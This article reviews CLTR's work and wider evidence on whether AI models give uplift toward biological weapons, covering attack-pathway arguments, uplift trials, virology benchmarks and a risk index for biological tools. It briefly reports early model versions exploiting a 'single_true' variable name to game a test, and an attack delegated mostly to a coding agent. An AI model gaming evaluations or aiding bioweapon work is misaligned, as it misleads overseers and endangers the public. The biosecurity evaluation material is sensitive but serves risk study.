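# Paul-Enguerrand Fady and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on AI and biological misuse

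## Fady's role at CLTR and who wrote its AI reports

Paul-Enguerrand Fady is a biosecurity policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks. Biosecurity covers preventing disease outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and preparing for natural ones. Since 2023 CLTR's staff have argued that artificial intelligence could make biological weapons easier to develop, and have pressed the UK government to respond. Fady speaks publicly about that risk, but other people wrote CLTR's main reports on it. Fady's publications are mostly about DNA screening and a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

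Angus Mercer, a lawyer who used to run external affairs at the UK's Department for International Development, co-founded CLTR and is its chief executive. CSER's *Angus Mercer*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes CLTR as a non-profit that connects policymakers with academics. CLTR's home page in March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, listed its core areas as AI risk, biological risk and the way governments manage risk. Besides writing reports, CLTR's staff advise officials, look for weaknesses in policy decisions, run workshops and help to place experts inside government. In February 2026 the minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) "regularly engages" CLTR, partly through CLTR's membership of an advisory panel on engineering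 biology. Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) reproduces his answer.

Fady was a Biosecurity Policy Manager at CLTR in April 2026. By August he was a Senior Biosecurity Policy Manager, the title given in the notes to his interview *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity* on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. CLTR has a separate post of AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager, which Richard Moulange held when he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Moulange has a Cambridge doctorate in biostatistical machine learning.

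### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general AI system that learns mainly from text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language. For example, a baker whose sourdough will not rise can describe the flour, temperature and timing to an LLM and get a list of likely causes.

An AI-enabled biological tool learns from biological data and does a narrower job. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) gives AlphaFold as an example of a biological model. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A chemist might use it to study an enzyme that removes stains in laundry detergent, but could not have a conversation with it about the enzyme. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by four CLTR staff and associates (Smith, Rose and colleagues), defines these tools as "narrow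 but highly capable" and shortens the name to BTs. Some other authors use the term "biological design tools", usually for tools that propose new proteins or other biological parts instead of predicting how existing ones behave.

Either kind of system could add to the danger in two ways. It could lower barriers by reducing the knowledge, skill, time or money needed to cause biological harm, so that more people could do it. It could also raise the ceiling, which means increasing the worst harm that an already capable actor could cause. A government with a large weapons programme has few barriers left to lower, so the worry there is that AI would raise the ceiling. Moulange was describing this case when he told 80,000 Hours that AI might help even Russia to build things "worse than we have ever seen on Earth".

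Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other resources available, such as a search engine. If six in ten beginners can finish a piece of laboratory coursework with a search engine and seven in ten can finish it with an LLM, the uplift is one more beginner in ten, however fluent the LLM's answers were. An LLM that only repeats a textbook may give no uplift to someone who owns it.

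Much of the disagreement over uplift is about tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A cook, for example, learns by touch rather than from a recipe when the butter in puff pastry is too warm. If making biological weapons depends heavily on such skill, a system that produces text removes only part of the difficulty.

Two safeguards recur in CLTR's work. The first is synthetic nucleic acid screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. The UK Government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers both accidental and deliberate misuse. It also aims to avoid delaying legitimate orders, which laboratories place every day for ordinary research. The second is managed access, in which developers give users different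 levels of access to a software tool according to its risk and the users' verified need. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework for biological AI tools that combines risk levels, tiers of access and ways of verifying that a user is legitimate.

### Who signed what

Cassidy Nelson, CLTR's head of biosecurity policy, and Sophie Rose wrote the report that began this line of work, *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*. CLTR announced in *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work* that Rose had come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to build up its biosecurity programme. Nelson and Rose introduced the report in a short notice, *Report launch*, which described its subject as the effect of AI tools on each step from malicious intention to deliberate release. They also warned that people might overstate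 the threat as well as miss it.

Other publications cite the report under a second, longer title. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists it as *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, dated October 2023. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses the same title but puts Rose before Nelson.

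CLTR has been interested in DNA orders for just as long. In October 2023 its biosecurity unit ran a workshop for DSIT on the obstacles to screening them, and Nelson and Rose announced the resulting report in a second *Report launch* notice.

James Smith and Moulange joined Nelson and Rose as authors in 2024. The four wrote the policy paper on biological tools already quoted, which recommended first steps for the UK government, and a companion piece, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* (Smith, Rose and colleagues). They also wrote *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse*, which the reference list of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) dates to July 2024 and credits to Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson, in that order.

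CLTR then worked with RAND, a much larger policy research organisation, on the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which assesses how far such tools could be misused. RAND's page for a later project, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, describes the index as a collaboration between the two. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, lists the index in its bibliography as a CLTR technical report of September 2025. The lead author is Webster, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites "Webster et al." as the source of a chart on the growing number of biological tools.

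Fady's name appears on a different group of publications. One is a set of annexes to the *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*, an analysis that CLTR published in December 2025 and presented to DSIT the following month. Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, lists the annexes on its website with Fady as first author, followed by Nelson, Richard Bruns and Isaac Heron. The annexes' document identifier has the same publisher prefix as CLTR's other recent work, which makes the listing more credible. The listing doesn't show who wrote the main report, but first authorship of the annexes suggests that Fady had a large part in the project.

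The other two are about mirror life. Fady and J. L. Ciccone published computer simulations of antibiotics in November 2025. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, by Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, followed in January 2026 and is a guide to which research in that field is safe to do.

| Date | Publication | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development* | Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose |
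| After the October 2023 workshop | *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening: Overcoming challenges with implementation* | Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose (launch notice) |
| 2024 | *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools* | James Smith, Sophie Rose, Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson |
| 2024 | *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* | James Smith, Sophie Rose, Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson |
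| July 2024 | *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* | Sophie Rose, Richard Moulange, James Smith and Cassidy Nelson |
| Probably 2024 | *Capability-Based Risk Assessment for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* | Unconfirmed |
| September 2025 | *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (with RAND) | Webster and colleagues |
| 28 November 2025 | *Simulations suggest that antibiotics would not work on mirror bacterial targets* | Paul-Enguerrand Fady and J. L. Ciccone |
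| December 2025 | *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK* | Annexes: Paul-Enguerrand Fady, Cassidy Nelson, Richard Bruns and Isaac Heron. Main report: unconfirmed |
| 16 January 2026 | *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* | Paul-Enguerrand Fady, Sarah Winthrope, James Walker and Cassidy Nelson |

Fady is not a known author of any CLTR report on AI and biological misuse. He could be in the table's unconfirmed byline or among the unnamed co-authors in "Webster et al.", but there is no known evidence of either.

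Fady may have joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience after its 2023 report, which would explain part of the pattern. A copy of CLTR's *Our Team* page from May 2024 lists eleven staff, including Nelson and Rose but not Fady. The page is weak evidence, though, because it also omits Smith and Moulange, whose names are both on CLTR papers from that year. Moulange may have been there as a fellow at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange* gives his position as Senior AI–Biosecurity Fellow at CLTR while he was still a doctoral candidate.

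Fady and colleagues record that he attended a UK government roundtable on mirror life in January 2025, and they describe him as being from CLTR. If he already worked there, he had been on the staff for at least eight months when the Global Risk Index came out, so his start date cannot explain why someone else led it. The reason is probably that staff divided the work, with Moulange covering AI and Fady covering screening and mirror life.

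The arguments in the 2023 and 2024 reports are those of Nelson, Rose, Smith and Moulange. Fady works in the same small unit and may well agree with them, but his own statement on AI is the August 2026 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, and only part of that is about AI. According to the chapter list, roughly the first 26 minutes cover the balance between attack and defence, defensive uses of AI, and the release and testing of models. About another 26 minutes are on DNA screening, 28 are on mirror life, and the rest is on medical supply chains and stockpiles.

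### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such an organism would be difficult to control and impossible to eradicate once released, partly because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years until the first mirror organism on current trends.

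The warning left policymakers with a problem that Fady and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments want better evidence before they restrict research, but some of the missing knowledge is what someone would need to build a mirror organism. Fady and colleagues propose sorting the open questions and pursuing only those that improve preparedness without helping anyone build one.

Fady told Ireland that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium, and he proposed a minimal rule: "don't do research that will directly lead to the creation of mirror life". But he said he could accept mirror-image components for manufacturing as long as nobody put them into a living organism or synthetic cell. He also wants laboratories to test whether the immune system really would fail to detect mirror bacteria, which might show that the risk is lower than he and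 others have feared.

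## The argument that AI lowers barriers to biological misuse

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argued that LLMs and biological tools pose different dangers. He expected LLMs mainly to lower barriers to misuse, because they make existing knowledge easier to find and use. He expected biological design tools, a term he introduced, mainly to raise the ceiling of potential harm, because they could help skilled people design things that nature has not produced. Together, the two would raise that ceiling and enable more people to reach it.

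| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Without biological design tools | Only a few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| With biological design tools | The worst possible harm increases | The worst possible harm increases, and more people can cause it |

Sandbrink wrote that design tools might lower barriers too, if their designs became good enough to work without laboratory testing. He called the risks largely speculative and asked for careful studies comparing AI with ordinary internet access.

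CLTR's staff use the same two ideas but distinguish them less sharply. Nelson and Rose concentrated on specialised tools in their 2023 report, yet their launch notice singled out the threat of lower barriers to misuse, which Sandbrink associated more with LLMs. Rose sounded closer to Sandbrink in April 2024, when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into engineering biology (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). She said a biological tool offers "one piece of enabling information" within a sophisticated project, which she would not expect a biology undergraduate to complete. Sandbrink and CLTR disagree most clearly about whom LLMs help. Sandbrink stressed non-experts, while CLTR's 2024 report on near-term misuse expected the biggest gains among people who already had some skill.

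### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about lower barriers has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause biological harm, and a lack of knowledge or skill holds them back.
2. AI can supply some of what they lack.
3. The obstacles that remain, such as getting materials and equipment, would not stop them anyway.
4. So more people could succeed.

The fourth premise does not follow directly from the second, because an attack is a sequence of stages and, as Rose told the peers, an attacker has to get through the "entire pathway". Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of passing each one. Its chance of finishing is about 3%. An AI system that raises the chance of passing one stage from 50% to 90% raises the chance of finishing to nearly 6%. If the group cannot pass one of the other stages, its chance of finishing is zero with or without the AI.

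Nelson and Rose built their 2023 report around such a sequence, from malicious intention to deliberate release. They wanted to specify where AI might contribute so that governments could see where to intervene. They also sorted biological tools by what they can do, how mature those abilities are, and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. Maturity matters because a worrying ability that still barely works calls for monitoring, while one that works well may already improve someone's chances of causing harm.

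*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* summarises a sequence of this kind that Nelson had earlier described with Anders Sandberg. In it, someone forms a harmful or misguided intention, has a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genetic sequence, turns the data into something living, grows and tests it, and releases it.

An LLM might help with the idea and the planning on this path, and a biological tool with the data. During the laboratory stages, a chatbot could suggest why an experiment had failed, though a person would still have to repeat it. Researchers know less about the last stage. Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him as calling the operational side of weapons development "a little less well understood", since most tests of AI models concentrate on designing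 and producing a pathogen.

### Intent

Biological attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry one out, in which case an AI system that supplies knowledge would change little. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Stephanie Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

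The reply is based on the few groups that did have the intent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, as did al-Qaeda in the early 2000s. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that both made "stupid mistakes", some of which an AI system could now help someone avoid. According to Sandbrink, Aum's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols, but still could not get a crucial procedure to work. Sandbrink thinks tailored instructions and troubleshooting might have made the difference, though he accepts that the cult also failed for other reasons. The two cases show that people with intent, money and training can still get stuck on technical problems, but they can't establish how many other groups would have succeeded with better advice.

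AI might also affect intent. A person who had assumed that biological weapons were out of reach might try to make one if a chatbot made the task look manageable, even if the chatbot's help was poor. Sandbrink raises this possibility, as does Batalis in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer otherwise sceptical about how much chatbots add.

Low intent is a good reason to expect few attempts. It is less reassuring about a contagious disease, where one success could be enough.

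### Public information and practical skill

One objection to the second premise is that the information is already public. Batalis points to school biology courses, free online videos and iGEM, an international competition in which more than 75,000 people have learned to build biological systems from DNA parts. She concludes that both novices and experts could cause biological harm without AI. The objection about intent strengthens this one. If the information has been available for years and attacks are still rare, a lack of information can't be the main thing preventing them.

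But people can have access to information without being able to find what they need. Götting sees a "stark qualitative difference" between typing one question and searching for the pieces separately, probably without success. An LLM can also point out something the user did not know to ask about, which Sandbrink considers an important advantage over a search engine. In 2023, chatbots often made things up, and Batalis doubted that their answers were complete or accurate enough to create a real-world risk. Sandbrink expected that problem to fade as the models improved.

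Rose gave the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee the example of a researcher whose cells aren't growing and who doesn't know why. Normally the researcher would ask a more experienced colleague, and without one may get no further. An internet forum might eventually provide an answer, but a chatbot can discuss the problem during the experiment and look at a picture of the results.

How much this helps depends on what sort of tacit knowledge is missing. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds:

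- Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory for using a pipette. A chatbot leaves it largely untouched.
- Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that nobody has properly documented but that an experienced person could explain if asked.
- Communal knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields, so that no one of them has all of it.

LLMs could plausibly help with the second and third kinds. Moulange thinks they already do. He told 80,000 Hours that scores on a virology troubleshooting test had disproved the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier, although he agreed that such a test can't measure how well someone handles a pipette. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon. The second premise is therefore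 fairly strong for skills that people can put into words, but much weaker for skills that they have to practise.

### Materials and equipment

An attacker with perfect advice would still need a place to work, materials and equipment. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, judged that a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder most users of AI in biotechnology. Batalis similarly argues that the designs from biological tools are digital predictions, which cause no physical harm until somebody produces them.

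Moulange uses much the same argument against people who think a superintelligent AI could simply decide to make a weapon. He says such a system would need a laboratory, sophisticated equipment and people able to use it, and that governments can put barriers in the way of each.

These obstacles may be lower than they sound. Piers Millett, who runs the biosecurity organisation IBBIS and gave evidence alongside Rose, told the peers that serious harm does not require a maximum-containment laboratory. Britain's own weapons programme in the 1940s had nothing close to one. Automation might also reduce the need for trained people. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

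Organisation is also an obstacle. According to Sandbrink, the Soviet and Iraqi programmes had trouble coordinating large teams in secret, and a group that could hand some of its scientific work to AI would have to trust fewer people with the secret.

This third premise still looks like the weakest of the four. CLTR's own policy advice depends on governments being able to make it false. When the peers asked Rose where to intervene, she named access to materials first. If sellers of DNA reliably turned away dangerous customers, better advice from a chatbot would help an attacker much less. The argument is strongest where those physical controls are weak or missing.

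### Who would gain most

Even if the first three premises hold, AI may not make everyone more dangerous. A complete beginner may fail however good the help is, and a large state programme may not need help.

CLTR's 2024 report on near-term misuse compared five types of actor: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups that were somewhat, moderately or highly capable. It predicted that most of the uplift would go to actors in the middle, who are already fairly capable but still have room to improve. Moulange, one of its authors, described the reasoning to 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He has since gone on secondment to the UK government, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes that the views are his own.

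As a rough illustration, if AI tripled everyone's odds of success, a group with an even chance would go from 50% to 75%. A novice with a 0.5% chance would reach about 1.5%, and a state programme that already succeeds 99% of the time would gain less than one percentage point. Which groups fall in the middle depends on the difficulty of the task. For the simplest attacks they might be novices, while only a state programme or a top academic laboratory would be close enough to making a mirror organism for AI to make the difference.

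Moulange thinks AI companies have paid too much attention to novices. Many of their safety policies set a danger threshold at the point where a model could help a non-expert build a known biological threat, on the assumption that novices would benefit first. As a counterexample, he cites programming, where AI tools have helped professional software engineers much more than people who have never written code. He suspects that the focus on novices is partly a matter of convenience, since undergraduates are cheaper to recruit for a study than people with doctorates.

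The comparison is persuasive about who gains most per person, but the total danger could still grow most among novices, because they far outnumber capable groups. In the calculation above, if a hundred novices tried for every middling group, the novices' small gains would add up to about four times as many extra successes as the groups' gains. CLTR's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that few novices would try or that nearly all of them would give up early.

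Some governments also belong in the middle. Moulange notes that the US State Department assesses North Korea as having an active weapons programme but not the full range of abilities that the most sophisticated programmes have had. AI might first lower barriers for a country in that position and later raise the ceiling.

### Near-term and longer-term concerns

In the 2024 report, the "near term" meant the two years to mid-2026. According to Moulange, the main concern in that period was that AI would help those middling actors. The Soviet Union could already make pandemic viruses in the 1980s, so he and his co-authors thought AI was unlikely to add much to a programme on that scale unless the goal was a weapon much worse than any known virus. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center also treat lower barriers as the most immediate risk.

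In the 2026 interview, Moulange placed two other dangers further in the future. One is that AI could speed up work towards mirror bacteria. The other is an AI system that develops and uses biological weapons itself, which he thinks people should be worrying about well within the decade.

Sandbrink expected biological design tools to put pressure on existing controls over dangerous sequences quite soon. His longer-term concerns included an LLM that could carry out scientific work with little human input. His forecasts therefore did not divide neatly into near-term risks from LLMs and longer-term risks from biological tools.

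AI agents make the division even harder to maintain. An agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that carries out a series of actions, such as running software, instead of only answering questions. Until recently, most people stayed away from biological tools because they were difficult to use. The writer of the Transformer article, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's public database and soon got lost in the technical labels. In 2023 Batalis thought novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully unless a chatbot could choose the right one, run it and explain the results in plain language. She judged early attempts at this too immature to make up for a beginner's lack of expertise.

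Moulange expects that arrangement to become standard in computational biology, with scientists describing a task in ordinary language and an agent picking the tools, running them in the right order and reporting back. By July 2026 there was some evidence that this had begun. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cites evaluations in which agents could already do the initial work of selecting and operating several biological tools. It warns that combining agents with these tools could both lower barriers to misuse and raise the ceiling of harm.

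Moulange thinks how much AI helps depends largely on whether the human or the AI performs each step. An expert on bacteria who wanted to work with viruses would benefit somewhat from coaching, but much more from an agent that could operate the virology tools. He compares this with a cyberattack disclosed in 2025, in which the attackers reportedly left about 90% of the work to Anthropic's coding agent. He argues that they wouldn't have attempted it if they had needed to step in at every moment.

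An agent of this kind lets less skilled people use the tools that Sandbrink expected to extend what experts could do, without spending years learning how. A danger that seemed long-term could therefore arrive early. But an agent that runs design software produces only a computer file, which the user would still have to turn into something physical. The Frontier Model Forum thinks cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, could make that step easier as they become more automated. Moulange says fully automated ones are not certain to arrive soon, and wants governments and companies to secure them carefully as the technology advances.

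### Attack and defence

According to the show notes on the Future of Life Institute Podcast website, Fady's August 2026 interview begins with how new tools could help people who protect against disease develop vaccines and diagnostics faster, while also lowering barriers to misuse. The notes don't include his view of which side gains more.

Moulange has been more explicit. He thinks nobody yet knows. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours put to him the pessimistic case that an attacker with good design tools could choose or create a strain that existing vaccines do not cover. Moulange replied that the outcome depends partly on which tools people build, since developers could make vaccine-design software widely available without making it equally easy to modify a virus. He is especially keen on using AI to spot unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and to work out whether a pathogen was engineered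 and who made it. A government that expects to be identified has more reason not to attack. He was less impressed by people who accept that the risks are growing but assume that better vaccines will deal with them.

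## The evidence and how other assessments read it

### Two early studies of attack planning

The most direct way to measure uplift would be to have people try to make a biological weapon with and without AI, but that would be unethical. Researchers have instead tested parts of the process, starting with planning.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), one of two studies published in January 2024, described a RAND exercise in which small teams played attackers and wrote plans. Some teams had an LLM and the internet, while others had only the internet. Each had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND concluded that the LLMs of the time "did not measurably change" the risk of an attack. The plans written with an LLM were marginally less viable than the others, according to the news site DailyAI, and no team produced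 a workable one. But there were few teams, so one unusually able group could have changed the result.

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students work individually on written research tasks covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The graders did not know who had used it. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it.

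Some critics disputed the statistics. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the main objection was to a correction that changed which results counted as significant. Researchers who test many outcomes often require stronger evidence for each one, because a few will look impressive by luck. Walsh also thought that even OpenAI's phrase "mild uplift" might be too strong, because the participants had only looked up information. With 100 people, the study could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. It would probably have missed a modest benefit.

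The experts gained more than three times as much as the students, but this is weak evidence for CLTR's view that AI mostly helps people who already have some skill. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and OpenAI warned against comparing the two groups.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's participants used a version of GPT-4 that had no web browsing or other tools, and later models have far more biological knowledge.

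### What the models know

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, including why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio chose methods that people could misuse but left out openly hazardous material. Experts scored only about 22%, partly because they had to pick every correct option and no wrong ones to get a question right.

AI models surpassed experts at troubleshooting virology work some time ago. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's notes on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cites OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of experts. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the test and beat every expert who had taken it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6 Astra scored 58%, and its successor scored about 61% in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2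 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026).

Progress on other subjects has been less steady. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. The virology scores also come from versions with some safeguards switched off, and they leave out any question the model refused. They measure what a model knows, and an ordinary user might get less out of it.

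Many biologists would object that answering quiz questions is very different from working in a laboratory. OpenAI has tried to test something closer to laboratory work with 156 troubleshooting questions. Scientists based these on procedures they had used themselves and altered them so that the answers were not online. GPT-6 Astra scored 48% overall and 63% on the questions it didn't refuse. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36%.

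Even these questions describe the problem clearly, but the problem is rarely that clear when a real experiment fails. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, makes a similar criticism of tests built around images from scientific papers. Authors select those images for publication, whereas someone at a bench may have a blurry picture and two results that disagree. Question-based tests also can't show whether a beginner would know what to ask.

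### Novices with and without AI

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The LLMs often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the LLMs' full capabilities.

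The results were much less dramatic in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

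Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without them. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to about 2.6 times it. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a large increase.

Other measurements slightly favoured the LLM users. On the cell culture task, which meant keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues found the LLM group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked across the tasks. Pooling the data, they estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards, so it deserves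 less weight than the main result. The most natural reading is still that LLMs gave a modest benefit.

Participants with and without LLMs both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped them. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong in a task that required specific DNA sequences.

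The gain was fourfold on a computer and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory, which is consistent with the objection about tacit knowledge. However, the two studies used different tasks, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much tacit knowledge matters.

It is also hard to say whether the laboratory trial was easier or harder than a real attack would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to buy anything suspicious or hide what they were doing. But they worked alone and had only eight weeks, while a determined group could divide the work and keep going for years. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which scored well below current ones on virology questions.

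The more serious limitation for CLTR's argument is that the participants were novices. A weak result among novices is roughly what you would expect from CLTR's 2024 report on near-term misuse, but it can't confirm that better-trained people gain more. Hong and colleagues found no difference according to prior experience in biology, though nearly everyone in the trial had very little. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

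### Evaluations of the 2026 models

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, described a shift in SecureBio's work from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Much of the newer testing therefore gives an AI agent a task to complete. In one test, the agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific paper that describes it. OpenAI reported that an unrestricted version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the original tools' performance. GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from 78% to 107% across tasks, so in some cases its copy outperformed the original.

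SecureBio's biologists also hold long conversations with the models. They judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both helpful and harmful uses, although a human still had to make up for its weak judgement. This is the most direct support for CLTR's prediction about skilled users, but it comes from a few specialists who had no comparison group working without AI.

OpenAI divides dangerous capability into two levels, High and Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company puts the model at High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI tests for Critical capability by asking models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all four current tests. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 when predicting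 how mutations would affect a well-studied human protein.

Those thresholds are partly guesswork. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and for three of the four it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests can also go wrong in more mundane ways. In an older test, now retired, the models were not meant to be told that each question had a single right answer. Some early model versions inferred this from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

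Evaluators are also beginning to test laboratory work in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, with benign organisms as stand-ins. A simulation can show whether an agent plans sensibly and recovers from errors, but not how often the physical work would fail.

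There is a little evidence from actual use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists asked its Claude chatbot for help with work that might also have been useful to someone making a biological weapon. These cases are a reason to take CLTR's concern about skilled people seriously, because the users were scientists. But research that could support a weapon often has a legitimate purpose, and five cases from one company cannot show how common misuse is.

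### The Global Risk Index

None of these experiments measures the danger from specialised biological tools very well. Smith and colleagues argued in 2024 that such tools could help with several steps in developing a weapon, and Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, suggested they might pose greater risks than chatbots. CLTR and RAND compiled their Global Risk Index to find out which tools deserve the most concern.

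The index scores each tool on its misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). Nelson and Rose had already sorted tools by ability and maturity in 2023. Availability matters because a reliable tool that anyone can download is harder to control than one that stays inside a company.

Webster and colleagues applied the index to 57 state-of-the-art tools. They rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case assessment. According to RAND, several of the Red tools could help predict which mutations might let a pathogen escape immunity. This ability is also useful for designing vaccines.

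The 2026 International AI Safety Report states that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. These percentages match 13 of 57 tools and 8 of those 13, so they almost certainly come from the index and don't independently confirm its warning. The Safety Report also states that only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards.

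The 23% figure covers only leading tools, and the share would probably be lower for biological software in general. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute, and nobody has tested whether people given the Red tools get further than people without them. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the index does not name the tools it assessed. This is understandable, since a public list could help people who intend harm choose a tool.

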